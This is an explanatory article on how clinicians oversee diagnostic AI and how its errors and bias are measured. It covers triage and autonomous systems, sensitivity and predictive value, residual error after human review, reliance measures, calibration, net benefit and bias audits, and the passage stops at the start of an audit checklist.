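# Human oversight of diagnostic AI in medicine and how its errors and bias are measured

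## What diagnostic AI does and who checks it

Diagnostic AI is software that uses information about a patient, such as a scan, a heart tracing or a written note, to indicate what disease the patient may have. Developers build most of it by machine learning. They give a program many past examples labelled with the right answer, and the program adjusts its internal settings until its answers match the labels. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, list its clinical uses, including screening, sorting cases by urgency, choosing between possible diagnoses and predicting how a disease will develop.

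A program that did well on past records may do worse with a different scanner, at a different hospital, or on patients from groups that were rare in its training data. Hospitals therefore have someone check its results. This is usually the reader, the clinician who interprets the scan or test, who is often a radiologist because most authorised products work on images. How much protection the reader gives depends on what the software does and when the reader sees its output.

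### The main kinds of system

Image detection programs search a scan for signs of disease and mark where they are. Hall (2026) reported on one called Chest XRay in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may be sold in the United States, cleared the program to help find lung nodules (small spots that may be cancer), air that has leaked around the lung, and abnormalities in the space between the lungs. Its developers started from a foundation model, a large model trained once on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks.

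Urgency triage programs check scans for only a few dangerous conditions and move suspicious ones up the radiologist's worklist, so that a patient with a bleed does not wait behind routine cases. The company Aidoc (2026) sells an FDA-cleared triage program for abdominal CT scans. It claims that nearly 2,000 hospitals use its wider platform and that the platform has analysed more than 120 million cases.

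Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) includes a program that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over up to five years from digital breast tomosynthesis, an X-ray method that produces a layered picture of the breast. A radiologist cannot confirm such a forecast by examining the image more closely, so the important measure is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the disease appears. Of the women the program puts at 3%, about 3 in 100 should go on to develop cancer.

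Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that respond in writing, can comment on a clinician's notes. Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, introduced a tool called AI Consult that checks the clinician's entries during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal with an explanation. The clinician still makes the decisions. The tool uses only the notes, so it cannot take into account a symptom the clinician never asked about. Baydili and colleagues warn that fluent answers from such models can leave out an important alternative diagnosis, build on a false premise in the question, or sound more certain than the evidence allows.

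Regulators have much less experience with LLMs than with image software. As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI (software that produces new text or images) or an LLM, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA plans to mark devices with LLM functions in a future version of its public list. Aidoc is developing a program that drafts chest X-ray reports for a clinician to approve. The FDA has given the program a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale.

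### What the accuracy figures mean

The accuracy of a diagnostic program is measured against a reference standard, the best available evidence of what the patient had. For a suspected cancer, this may be a biopsy or years of follow-up. For a bleed in the brain, it may be the agreed opinion of several specialists who also see later scans. A weak reference standard can hide errors. If a hospital judges the program against the radiologist's report, and the radiologist saw the program's output before writing it, a mistake that both made will be counted as correct.

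In a hypothetical set of 10,000 head scans, 100 show a brain bleed according to the reference standard. An AI program detects 90% of the bleeds and correctly clears 95% of the other scans.

| | Bleed | No bleed | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| AI clears the scan | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Four terms describe this table:

- Prevalence is the share of the examined patients who have the disease. Here it is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%.
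- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom a test or reader correctly flags: 90 out of 100, or 90%. The other 10 are misses.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom a test or reader correctly clears: 9,405 out of 9,900, or 95%. The other 495 are false alarms.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who really have the disease: 90 out of 585, or about 15%.

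When 1% of patients have a bleed, a program with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity is right about once in every six or seven alarms, though people new to the subject often expect nine in ten. Patients without a bleed outnumber those with one by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among the sick. In an emergency department where 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a bleed, the same program would produce 900 correct flags and 450 false alarms, and the positive predictive value would rise to 67%. A positive predictive value from one hospital is therefore of little use to another until the second hospital knows its own prevalence.

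Overall accuracy, the share of all scans that the program gets right, is a poor measure of its performance when disease is rare. In the example, it is just under 95%, but a program that labeled every scan disease-free would score 99%.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the cut-off someone sets for flagging a scan. Most programs calculate a score for each scan and flag those that score above the cut-off. Lowering it catches more bleeds but causes more false alarms, so two hospitals using the same software at different cut-offs can report quite different figures. Baydili and colleagues list the cut-off, or operating threshold, with prevalence and the reference standard among the factors that determine whether a diagnostic program is useful. They add that high accuracy on past records does not establish usefulness.

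### Where the human stands

The 10 misses and 495 false alarms come from the software alone. How many reach patients depends on the order in which people and software look at the scan.

In the simplest arrangement, the radiologist sees the program's marks or score beside each scan, in some departments only after giving a first opinion. She reads all 10,000 scans, so she has a chance to correct either type of error. But she may accept the program's suggestions without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. She may look at an unmarked scan more quickly than she would have without the software, and the 10 bleeds the program missed are all on unmarked scans.

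Triage works in much the same way, except that the program changes only the order in which radiologists read scans. They still read every scan, but a patient whose bleed the program misses waits in the ordinary queue. False alarms also cause delays, because they move 495 healthy patients ahead of others.

AI can also serve as the second reader. Many European breast screening programmes use double reading, in which two readers judge the same mammogram separately. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where people decide whether to call the woman back for tests. Some centres send every proposed recall to arbitration. Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm tested a version in which software replaced one of the two radiologists. The remaining radiologist can still catch a cancer that the software missed, and the arbitrators can dismiss the software's false alarms, though they may also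 dismiss a correct flag if they look again and see nothing. If both the radiologist and the software miss a cancer, it goes undetected at that screening, even if a second radiologist would have spotted it.

The software can also be used to decide how many radiologists read each scan. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this with mammograms. The software gave each examination a risk score, and one radiologist read the great majority while two read those with the highest scores. A radiologist still looks at every image, so a cancer with a wrongly low score can be found, but only one person reads it instead of the two who would under double reading. A wrongly high score mostly leads to an unnecessary second reading.

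The backstop reverses the usual order. The radiologist first reads the scan unaided and reaches a conclusion, which the software then compares with its own result. If the radiologist has cleared a scan that the software scores as highly suspicious, the software prompts a second look. The German company Vara built a safety net like this into its breast screening software. The software cannot bias the first reading, because the radiologist finishes it before any AI output appears. The radiologist can also dismiss a false alarm on the second look. However, the arrangement cannot catch a disease that both the radiologist and the software missed, and it usually does not correct the opposite mistake, in which the radiologist calls back a healthy patient. A backstop also needs a high cut-off to be workable, because at the settings in the example it would interrupt radiologists almost 500 times in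 10,000 scans, nearly always unnecessarily.

AI can also make a diagnosis without a clinician. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) names LumineticsCore as the first autonomous diagnostic AI. Clinic staff photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, and the software reports whether the photographs show signs of diabetic eye damage. If it reports damage, the patient goes to an eye specialist, who can recognise a false alarm. If it misses damage, no clinician sees the photograph at that visit, and the damage goes undetected until the next test or until the patient notices their sight failing.

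Some systems act alone only on scans they classify as normal. According to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), Vara obtained European certification in September 2026 to issue reports on normal breast screens in 32 countries without a radiologist's review. The source is a small news site, so the claim deserves caution until the certificate or the company's instructions for use confirm the conditions. In the brain-bleed example, if radiologists read only the 585 flagged scans, they would have 94% fewer scans to read and could still clear the 495 false alarms, but they would not see the 10 missed bleeds.

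Hospital managers have noticed the saving. The head of New York's public hospital system told a conference that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI" if the rules permitted it (Semafor, *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI*, 2026). He also claimed that AI now beats humans at spotting breast cancer. Even if he is right on average, replacing the radiologist removes the person who would have caught the software's mistakes, which may differ from a human's.

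In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, with a possible framework that grades risk on two scales (FDA, 2026). According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), one scale is the device's autonomy and the other is the harm that a wrong output could do. A health risk score that only provides information is at the low end of autonomy, and software that prescribes a drug by itself is at the high end.

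### Checking a case and checking a system

In these arrangements, readers do only case review. A clinician checks one AI output for one patient before acting on it, and may override it, meaning decide not to follow it. System monitoring, a separate activity, means tracking the software's performance over many patients after a hospital starts using it.

Radiologists' review of individual scans and monitoring of overall results cannot replace each other. Suppose a change of scanner lowers the brain-bleed program's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, so that it misses 20 bleeds in 10,000 scans instead of 10. A radiologist who reads 1,000 of those scans will meet one extra miss on average and cannot tell it from chance. Only someone who combines the results from many scans can see the change. This is an example of drift, a change in patients, equipment or practice that affects how the software performs.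 A hospital that follows up only the flagged scans can calculate the positive predictive value but not the sensitivity, because the missed bleeds are among the scans the program cleared. Monitoring relies on combined results, so it comes too late for the patient whose scan is being read.

Some tools try both to check individual results and to monitor a program's performance over time. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) describe one they built at Stanford University for software that detects brain bleeds. Hospitals can rarely see how commercial programs work internally, so the researchers trained five smaller models to do the same job and counted how many agreed with the main program on each scan. The radiologist can probably rely on a result when all five agree, but may need to look more closely or get a second opinion when none do.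 Tracking agreement over months could also show whether the main program is getting worse.

The group tested it on nearly 3,000 brain scans and weighed the errors that the alerts would catch against the burden of false alerts. When the main program had reported a bleed, alerts about low confidence improved accuracy at every level of prevalence. When it had reported no bleed, alerts helped a little at high prevalence, but at low prevalence false alerts often outweighed the gain. Among the 10,000 scans, for example, the program clears 9,415, and 9,405 of those have no bleed, so almost any alert on them wastes the radiologist's attention. But the remaining 10 patients have bleeds that the program missed, and they are in the greatest danger.

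Models can also agree and still be wrong. Fang and colleagues found that their monitor tended to fail on very faint bleeds and on features that look like bleeds, which radiologists also find hard. It performed unevenly across gender, age and racial groups, probably because some groups were scarce in the training data or differed between training and testing. Each new use needs its own labelled scans, which smaller hospitals may be unable to supply.

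The clinician who signs the report or treats the patient reviews individual cases. Rules on medical AI often rely heavily on this clinician, and critics doubt that one person can provide the oversight the rules expect. Several parties could monitor the system as a whole, each with a different view of the problem.

- The hospital has the patients, the scans and the later diagnoses, so it is best placed to see how a program does locally. Fang and colleagues say that most monitoring today still consists of laborious backward-looking reviews of small samples.
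- The developer knows how the program works and can fix it, and may have data from many sites. It also has a commercial reason to keep bad news quiet. Fang and colleagues want governments to consider making vendors enable monitoring as a condition of deployment, with an independent body possibly overseeing it, because vendors are reluctant to reveal how their models work.
- The regulator sees a product before sale and can demand evidence or withdraw it, but it does not see the daily results of each hospital.
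- A professional body can compare hospitals with one another. The ICE Community reported in 2026 that the American College of Radiology had approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, a document that sets out steps for imaging facilities to follow. The college also runs Assess-AI, a registry that helps practices monitor how their AI performs.

In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition to exempt certain detection, diagnosis and triage programs from review before sale, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. The agency cited uneven performance between devices, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, and it rejected the idea that manufacturers' own monitoring plans could replace its review. Four months later, however, in a discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asked whether it should accept more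 uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. It invited comments until 19 October 2026. If it takes that course, it will depend heavily on monitoring that most deployed systems lack, according to the Stanford group.

### How widely hospitals use it

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices is the nearest thing to an official count. Mesko reports that the list's 4 September 2026 update has 1,614 entries, of which 1,230 (76%) are in radiology, followed by cardiology with 154 and neurology with 76. The FDA authorised 181 of the 1,614 in the first half of 2026.

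Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed the 1,430 authorisations on the FDA's list up to the end of 2025. They found an average of two a year until 2015 and 331 in 2025. Later versions of the list give 335 for 2025 because the FDA adds some devices retrospectively. Radiology's share of authorisations peaked at 85.5% in 2020 to 2022 and fell to 77.5% in 2023 to 2025, as start-ups and technology companies brought out products for other specialties.

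The FDA's list is a rough measure of diagnostic AI. The agency compiles it largely by searching its public summaries for AI-related terms and cautions that it is not comprehensive. Lee and Youn counted each authorisation as one device, so a new version of an old product adds to the total, and the radiology entries include software that plans radiotherapy rather than diagnosing disease. About 96% of the authorisations came through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, normally without a new clinical trial. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, cites a review of 691 devices in which only 1.6% reported data from a randomised trial and fewer than 1% reported patients' health outcomes.

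Surveys of hospitals and doctors are a better guide to the use of diagnostic AI than authorisations, because, as Lee and Youn point out, authorisation does not mean adoption. The strongest figures come from the United Kingdom, where the clinical directors of all radiology departments answer an annual census. The Royal College of Radiologists reported in *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* that 75% of departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% in 2024. The most common use, in 58% of departments, was to help radiologists identify features on scans. Only 11% used it to draft reports. A department counts as a user even if it runs only one program on one type of scan, which may be why Fang and colleagues still describe clinical adoption in radiology as slow.

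American figures are less complete. *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*, an AuntMinnie article, described a survey in which about 47% of 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging had adopted cancer-detection AI. Members interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

The larger figures in the news often cover uses of AI other than diagnosis. The American Medical Association found in its 2026 survey that 81% of US physicians used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. But according to AuntMinnie, in *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*, the most common uses were summarising medical research and writing up notes. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI in their electronic record system in 2024. That figure covers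 any use of the technology, so the share of hospitals where an LLM comments on a diagnosis is probably much smaller.

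## How to calculate the error left after human review

In the hypothetical set of 10,000 head scans, the AI program misses 10 bleeds and raises 495 false alarms, a total of 505 errors before human review. A radiologist who checks the output will correct some of these errors but will occasionally override a correct result. The error that reaches patients depends on how often she does each, and on the mistakes that she and the program would have made working alone.

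### Three sources of final error

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, the sum is:

Final errors = AI errors the reviewer accepts + correct AI outputs she wrongly overrides + errors both make independently

The first and last terms both cover cases where the AI was wrong and its answer stood, so it is easy to count the same error twice. An error belongs in the first term if the reviewer would have judged the scan correctly on her own but deferred to the AI, and in the last if she would have made the same mistake without it. The two kinds of error also have different remedies. Hiding the AI's output until she has recorded an opinion may stop her deferring to it, but it does not help with a bleed that neither she nor the AI can detect.

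When nobody knows what she would have concluded alone, those two terms merge and the calculation needs only three rates:

Final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s

If e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of AI errors the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of correct AI outputs the reviewer changes to wrong ones, then review lowers the total number of errors only if e × c is larger than (1 − e) × s.

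Suppose the reviewer catches 3 of the 10 bleeds the program missed, dismisses 9 of its 90 true alarms and 396 of its 495 false ones, and raises no new false alarms on the scans it cleared.

| | AI alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds caught | 90 | 84 |
| Bleeds missed | 10 | 16 |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |
| Total errors | 505 | 115 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 84% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |

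The radiologist accepted 106 of the program's errors (7 missed bleeds and 99 false alarms) and overrode 9 correct outputs, leaving 115 errors. Six more patients with a bleed would go home undiagnosed, even though the hospital could truthfully announce that a human checks every result and that review cut errors by 77%. The claim that a human checks every result would be just as true if she had caught all 100 bleeds or only 50.

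Review raises sensitivity only if the reviewer recovers more missed bleeds than she loses by dismissing true alarms. At 90% sensitivity there are nine true alarms for every miss, so she must be more than nine times as likely to recover a miss as to dismiss a true alarm. In the example she is only three times as likely (30% against 10%). At 95% sensitivity she would need to be more than 19 times as likely, so the more sensitive the software is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve its sensitivity. The misses are all among the 9,415 cleared scans. If she opens only the 585 flagged ones, she recovers none, and the same nine dismissals lower sensitivity to 81%.

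Real reviewers can do much better than this. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,409 brain scans from 67 Moscow hospitals, where radiologists could consult the output of commercial programs while writing their reports. The scans contained 1,101 bleeds. The programs missed 45 of them and raised 293 false alarms, but none of these 338 errors appeared in the radiologists' reports. However, the radiologists left out 12 bleeds that the programs had flagged and raised 4 false alarms on scans the programs had cleared. All 16 final errors therefore fall in the second term of the formula, correct outputs that a human did not follow.

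The result may be less clear-cut than it looks, for two reasons. Using the software was optional, so some radiologists may never have looked at the flags on those 12 scans. The two experts who set the reference standard could also see the AI's result and the radiologist's report, which may have made them less likely to notice a bleed that the AI and the radiologist had both missed.

### Why overlap between errors matters

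Suppose a radiologist working without software also misses 10 of the 100 bleeds. If they are a different 10 from the program's, the two together could catch all 100. If the errors are independent, they will share about one miss and could catch 99. If both miss the same 10, they can catch only 90, and the program adds nothing to sensitivity. Both have a sensitivity of 90% in all three cases, so a hospital cannot work out from published accuracy figures how many misses they share. Even a program more sensitive than the radiologist can still miss bleeds that the radiologist catches. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* makes this point about machines and physicians in general.

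*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI and radiologist errors overlap at a Stockholm emergency hospital. The study ran three programs on 3,902 past head scans, of which 176 showed a bleed. The on-call radiologist, usually a trainee, had missed 24 of these. One program, whose maker asked to stay anonymous, found 64% of all the bleeds. It would have found about 15 of the 24 if its errors were independent of the radiologists', but it found only 3. Aidoc's program found 90% of all the bleeds and 17 of the 24, when it would have found about 22 if its errors were independent. Both programs did worse on the scans the radiologists had got wrong, presumably because some bleeds are hard for anyone to see. Many of the bleeds the radiologists missed were very small, shallow ones near the top of the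 brain.

Adding the weaker program to the on-call reader would have raised sensitivity from 86% to 88%, and adding Aidoc's would have raised it to 96%. Järlevi and colleagues describe these figures as upper limits because their calculation assumes a radiologist who accepts every correct flag and rejects every false one. Radiologists and programs may also miss more of the same bleeds than the study found. It counted a scan as bleed-free without further review if two radiologists and all three programs had cleared it, so a bleed that all five missed was not counted.

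Human and AI errors overlap less in some tasks. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* tested physicians and LLMs on written case descriptions. Depending on the model, the LLM failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases.

Theoretical work gives a more exact account of why shared errors are such a problem. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, model a person who has her own estimate of some unknown quantity and receives a second estimate from an AI. She believes that the AI's estimate tracks the truth to at least some minimum degree, δ, but does not know how well. If its errors are unrelated to hers, or tend in the opposite direction, she can give it a small fixed weight and be sure of doing better on average than if she ignored it. If the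 errors tend in the same direction, she can be sure of a gain only when:

γ < δ × (share of the variation in her own estimates that is noise)

Covariance measures how strongly the two sets of errors move together, and γ is the largest covariance she thinks possible. For a reader whose estimates are 20% noise, γ must be less than a fifth of δ. For an expert with 5% noise, it must be less than a twentieth, so a more accurate human can tolerate less shared error. Byun and Wilder compared people's and LLMs' errors on forecasting and social-science questions, not medical diagnosis, and found that they tended in the same direction.

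A reader can also mistake overlapping information for fresh evidence. If she suspects a bleed because of a bright patch, and the AI flags the scan because of the same patch, its agreement should not make her much more confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyzes the effects of this mistake, known as correlation neglect. When overlap is moderate, an assisted human outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone only if the AI's ability falls within a certain range. A weaker AI makes the human's performance worse, and a stronger one performs better alone. The range narrows as the overlap grows.

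Showing people the AI's answer can increase the overlap between their errors and the AI's. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 non-clinical raters on 3,957 questions about AI behaviour, facts and reasoning. Without help, groups of three raters were right on 62.5% of the questions and the AI on 65.3%. The humans were right and the AI wrong on 12.7%, so always choosing correctly between them would have scored 78%. When raters saw the AI's three best answers, their overall accuracy was similar, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The comparison was not designed to establish cause. The researchers also tested rules for choosing between the human and AI answers afterwards, mostly based on how confident each was. Even the best rule for each set-up was on average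 0.3 percentage points less accurate than relying on whichever source was better.

### What has to go on record

The simplest way to monitor reviewers is to count how often they override the software. In the example the reviewer overrides 408 outputs (3 + 9 + 396), or 4.1% of the total. Two other reviewers could have exactly the same override rate:

| | Missed bleeds recovered | True alarms dismissed | False alarms removed | Outputs overridden | Sensitivity after review |
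|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer in the example | 3 | 9 | 396 | 408 | 84% |
| Careful reviewer | 9 | 0 | 399 | 408 | 99% |
| Dangerous reviewer | 0 | 50 | 358 | 408 | 40% |

The agreement rate is no better, since it is just the remainder, 95.9% for all three. Khoruzhaya and colleagues reported 89.6% agreement between radiologists and software, but the radiologists were right in 338 of the 354 disagreements, so they were rarely ignoring good advice.

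Researchers who study reliance on AI have tried to distinguish justified from mistaken disagreement with its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field's measures, describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Researchers often measure the share of correct advice people follow and the share of incorrect advice they ignore. But as *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out, these measures don't distinguish people who recognised good advice from people who had already reached the same answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore restricts its reliance measures to cases where the person and the system initially disagreed.

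Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures along these lines in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out their formulas. In plain words:

Adoption of correct advice = cases where the reader was first wrong, the AI was right and the reader ended up right ÷ all cases where the reader was first wrong and the AI was right

Resistance to wrong advice = cases where the reader was first right, the AI was wrong and the reader ended up right ÷ all cases where the reader was first right and the AI was wrong

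If the AI is right on 40 scans that a reader first got wrong, and she switches to its answer on 30 of them, her adoption of correct advice is 75%. If it is wrong on 20 scans that she first got right, and she keeps her answer on 12, her resistance to wrong advice is 60%. The two figures need to be read together, because a reader who always accepts the AI's answer scores 100% on adoption and 0% on resistance, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse.

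Both formulas need the reader's first decision, the AI's output and the final decision for each patient, plus a reference standard to show which of them were right. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, recommend recording the same three and examining both the corrections and the correct answers that became incorrect. Hospitals usually have only the AI's output and the final decision. Without the first decision, nobody can tell whether the reviewer in the example would have found the 7 remaining bleeds by herself. If she would have, the software is doing harm; otherwise, she needs a better program or a second colleague.

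A study of dermatology questions shows what the full record makes possible. In Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians each answered 16 questions alone, saw an LLM's answer with its sources, and answered again. Of the 736 final answers, 128 were wrong, and the published counts allow all three terms of the formula to be worked out:

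- In 17 cases the physician gave up a correct answer when the LLM was wrong.
- In 67 cases the LLM was right and the physician still finished wrong. Most of these physicians had started with a wrong answer and kept it, but 6 abandoned a correct answer that the LLM had agreed with.
- In 44 cases both were wrong from the start, and no physician recovered.

Over half of the remaining errors came from physicians not using good advice, so a training course that only warned them against trusting the LLM would have addressed the smallest group of errors. The two reliance measures, both about 64%, do not show this because they leave out how often each situation arises. They also leave out the 44 shared errors.

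Recording a reader's first decision takes time, and it is impossible if the program's marks are on the screen when the reader opens the scan. When the program is used as a backstop, the radiologist reads first, so the first decision is already recorded. Even then, some changes of mind come from looking twice rather than from the advice. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot separate the two. Doing so would need a comparison group who reconsidered their answers without seeing the LLM's.

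### Calibration and net benefit

Many programs give a probability as well as a flag, and a reviewer can weigh 3% differently from 60% if the probabilities are accurate. To check this calibration, a hospital groups scans with similar scores and compares the share that show a bleed with the predicted probability. If a program scores 500 scans at about 10% and only 25 of them (5%) show a bleed, it overstates the risk twofold.

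A program that is well calibrated in one place can be badly calibrated in another. If it attached "15%" to every flag, that figure would be about right in the example but far too low in the emergency department with ten times as many bleeds, where two flags in three are correct. Li and Wang recommend checking calibration separately by scanner maker, by local prevalence and in patients with other conditions that change how the scan looks.

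A program can be well calibrated and still not be useful. If it gave all 10,000 scans a probability of 1%, its numbers would match the overall frequency exactly, but no radiologist could use them to choose which scan to read first. Calibration also doesn't determine how high a risk should be before someone acts on it, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing a cancer does four times as much harm as an unnecessary procedure, a patient should have the procedure when the risk is above 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 20%, according to *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*. At that threshold, the expected harms of acting and not acting are equal. According to the worked figures in *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, a 5% threshold implies that a missed cancer is 19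 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 30% threshold implies that it is 2.3 times as bad.

Net benefit uses this weight to put missed cases and false alarms on one scale:

Net benefit = true alarms ÷ n − (false alarms ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients and p is the threshold. With a 5% threshold, p ÷ (1 − p) is 1/19, so 19 false alarms cancel out one detected bleed. Applied to the 10,000 scans:

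| Value placed on one missed bleed | AI alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| 19 false alarms (5% threshold) | 90 − 495/19 = 63.9 | 84 − 99/19 = 78.8 |
| 99 false alarms (1% threshold) | 90 − 495/99 = 85 | 84 − 99/99 = 83 |

The results are in net bleeds caught per 10,000 scans. At the 5% threshold, the reviewed output is better. At the 1% threshold, the unreviewed output is slightly better, and the two are equal when one missed bleed counts as much as 66 false alarms. Whether this reviewer improves the output therefore depends partly on how missed bleeds are weighed against false alarms. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that patients and clinicians may hold different thresholds. The harm of a false alarm also varies from patient to patient. Järlevi and colleagues regard false alarms for brain bleeds as fairly easy to deal with by repeating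 the scan or observing the patient for longer, but warn that wrongly withholding blood thinners from an older person can cause serious harm.

Any program should also score higher than two policies that need no software, acting on everyone and acting on no one. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* treats this as the test of whether a program adds clinical value. Acting on no one always scores zero. Treating all 10,000 patients as if they had a bleed scores −421 at the 5% threshold and zero at the 1% threshold, so the program beats both policies at each threshold, with or without the reviewer.

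### What each kind of outcome proves

All of these calculations need someone to decide which final answers were wrong, and studies do this in ways that differ greatly in strength.

Experts' ratings of decisions are the weakest measure of the remaining error. A panel reads the notes and judges whether the diagnosis or treatment was reasonable. This is quick and works where no definitive test exists, but it shows only whether other clinicians approve. The panel also cannot mark down a physician for missing a symptom that nobody recorded.

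Accuracy against a reference standard is a better measure, because a biopsy result does not depend on how convincing the notes are, but it does not prove that patients benefit. Li and Wang's review gives the example of thyroid disease, where many cancers would never cause trouble and finding more of them can lead to more unnecessary surgery. The review also cites ThyNet, an ultrasound program that was more accurate than radiologists. In a simulation, using ThyNet reduced the share of patients needing a needle biopsy from 61.9% to 35.2%, but no patient had actually avoided a biopsy.

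Missed disease that is diagnosed later is stronger evidence about misses than a panel's review of the same images, because the panel might repeat errors that the radiologist and the software both made. In breast screening, these cases are interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear result and the next screening. However, results take months or years, patients may be diagnosed at a different hospital, and slow-growing disease may not be found in time to be counted. Later diagnoses also don't measure false alarms.

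The other measures are substitutes for patient health, which includes survival, disability and complications of treatment. Li and Wang describe programs that predict tiny deposits of thyroid cancer in the lymph nodes of the neck. They argue that a proper test would count how often the cancer returns and how often patients suffer permanent damage to the nerve that controls the voice or the glands that regulate calcium. None of the studies they discuss shows that acting on such predictions improves these outcomes. Health outcomes are also the hardest to measure, because serious harm is uncommon and depends on much besides the diagnosis. Six extra missed bleeds in 10,000 scans could be disastrous for those patients and their families without noticeably changing a hospital's death rate.

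A study can report an improvement in any outcome in absolute or relative terms. The physicians tested by Chanda and colleagues were wrong on 29.2% of questions alone and on 17.4% after seeing the LLM's answer, an absolute reduction of 11.8 percentage points and a relative reduction of 40%. If the 10 missed bleeds in the example also fell by 40%, 4 fewer patients in every 10,000 scanned would have a missed bleed. Relative figures can make a modest difference look very large. Khoruzhaya and colleagues report that the radiologists' diagnostic odds ratio, a single score that combines sensitivity and specificity, was 323 times the software's, though their sensitivity was only three points higher. The choice also matters when comparing groups of patients. If misses fall from 20% to 10% in one group and from 10% to 4% in another, the gap between them narrows from 10 points to 6, but the first group's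 risk of a miss rises from 2 times the second's to 2.5 times.

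## Audits of past records for bias between patient groups

An average error rate can look good while the software does much worse for some patients than for others. An audit for bias compares errors between groups, such as women and men, older and younger patients, or patients with different kinds of insurance. Researchers usually use past records, because the scans and diagnoses already exist and nobody's care depends on the result.

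### Four measures of bias

Auditors mostly compare these figures between groups:

- Missed disease is the share of patients with the disease whom the software clears. Researchers call equality on this measure equal opportunity.
- False alarms are measured as the share of patients without the disease whom the software flags. If groups match on both missed disease and false alarms, the program satisfies equalised odds.
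- Positive predictive value also varies between groups, and researchers call equality on it predictive parity.
- Calibration can be good for one group and poor for another. If a program gives a group risks of 10% when 20% of its members are ill, some of them may miss out on treatment.

These measures can conflict even when a program is equally sensitive and specific in every group. Suppose it has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in groups A and B, each with 1,000 patients, but the disease is twice as common in group B.

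| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 200 |
| Missed | 10 (10%) | 20 (10%) |
| False alarms | 90 (10% of the healthy) | 80 (10% of the healthy) |
| Correct flags | 90 | 180 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 69% |

The program satisfies equalised odds, yet a flagged patient in group A is as likely to be healthy as ill, while a flagged patient in group B is probably ill. Across both groups, 270 of the 440 flags are correct, so a probability of 61% attached to every flag would be calibrated overall but too high for group A and too low for group B.

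Equalising the positive predictive values would make another measure unequal. Lowering group B's value to 50% while keeping its 90% sensitivity would require 180 false alarms instead of 80, so 22.5% of its healthy members would get one. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites the general result that when a disease is more common in one group than another, no program that makes mistakes can have the same rates of missed disease and false alarms and the same positive predictive value in both.

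Auditors therefore have to choose a measure based on what the software is for. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues focused on missed disease because they were considering triage. A patient wrongly labelled healthy may wait or get no care, while a patient given the wrong diagnosis still sees a clinician who can correct it. For software that sends people for biopsies, a gap in positive predictive value might matter more, because one group would have more unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found.

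### How an audit works and how it can mislead

A typical audit has six steps:

1. Choose the version of the program and the cut-off that the hospital uses, and settle on the groups and the main measure before looking at any results.
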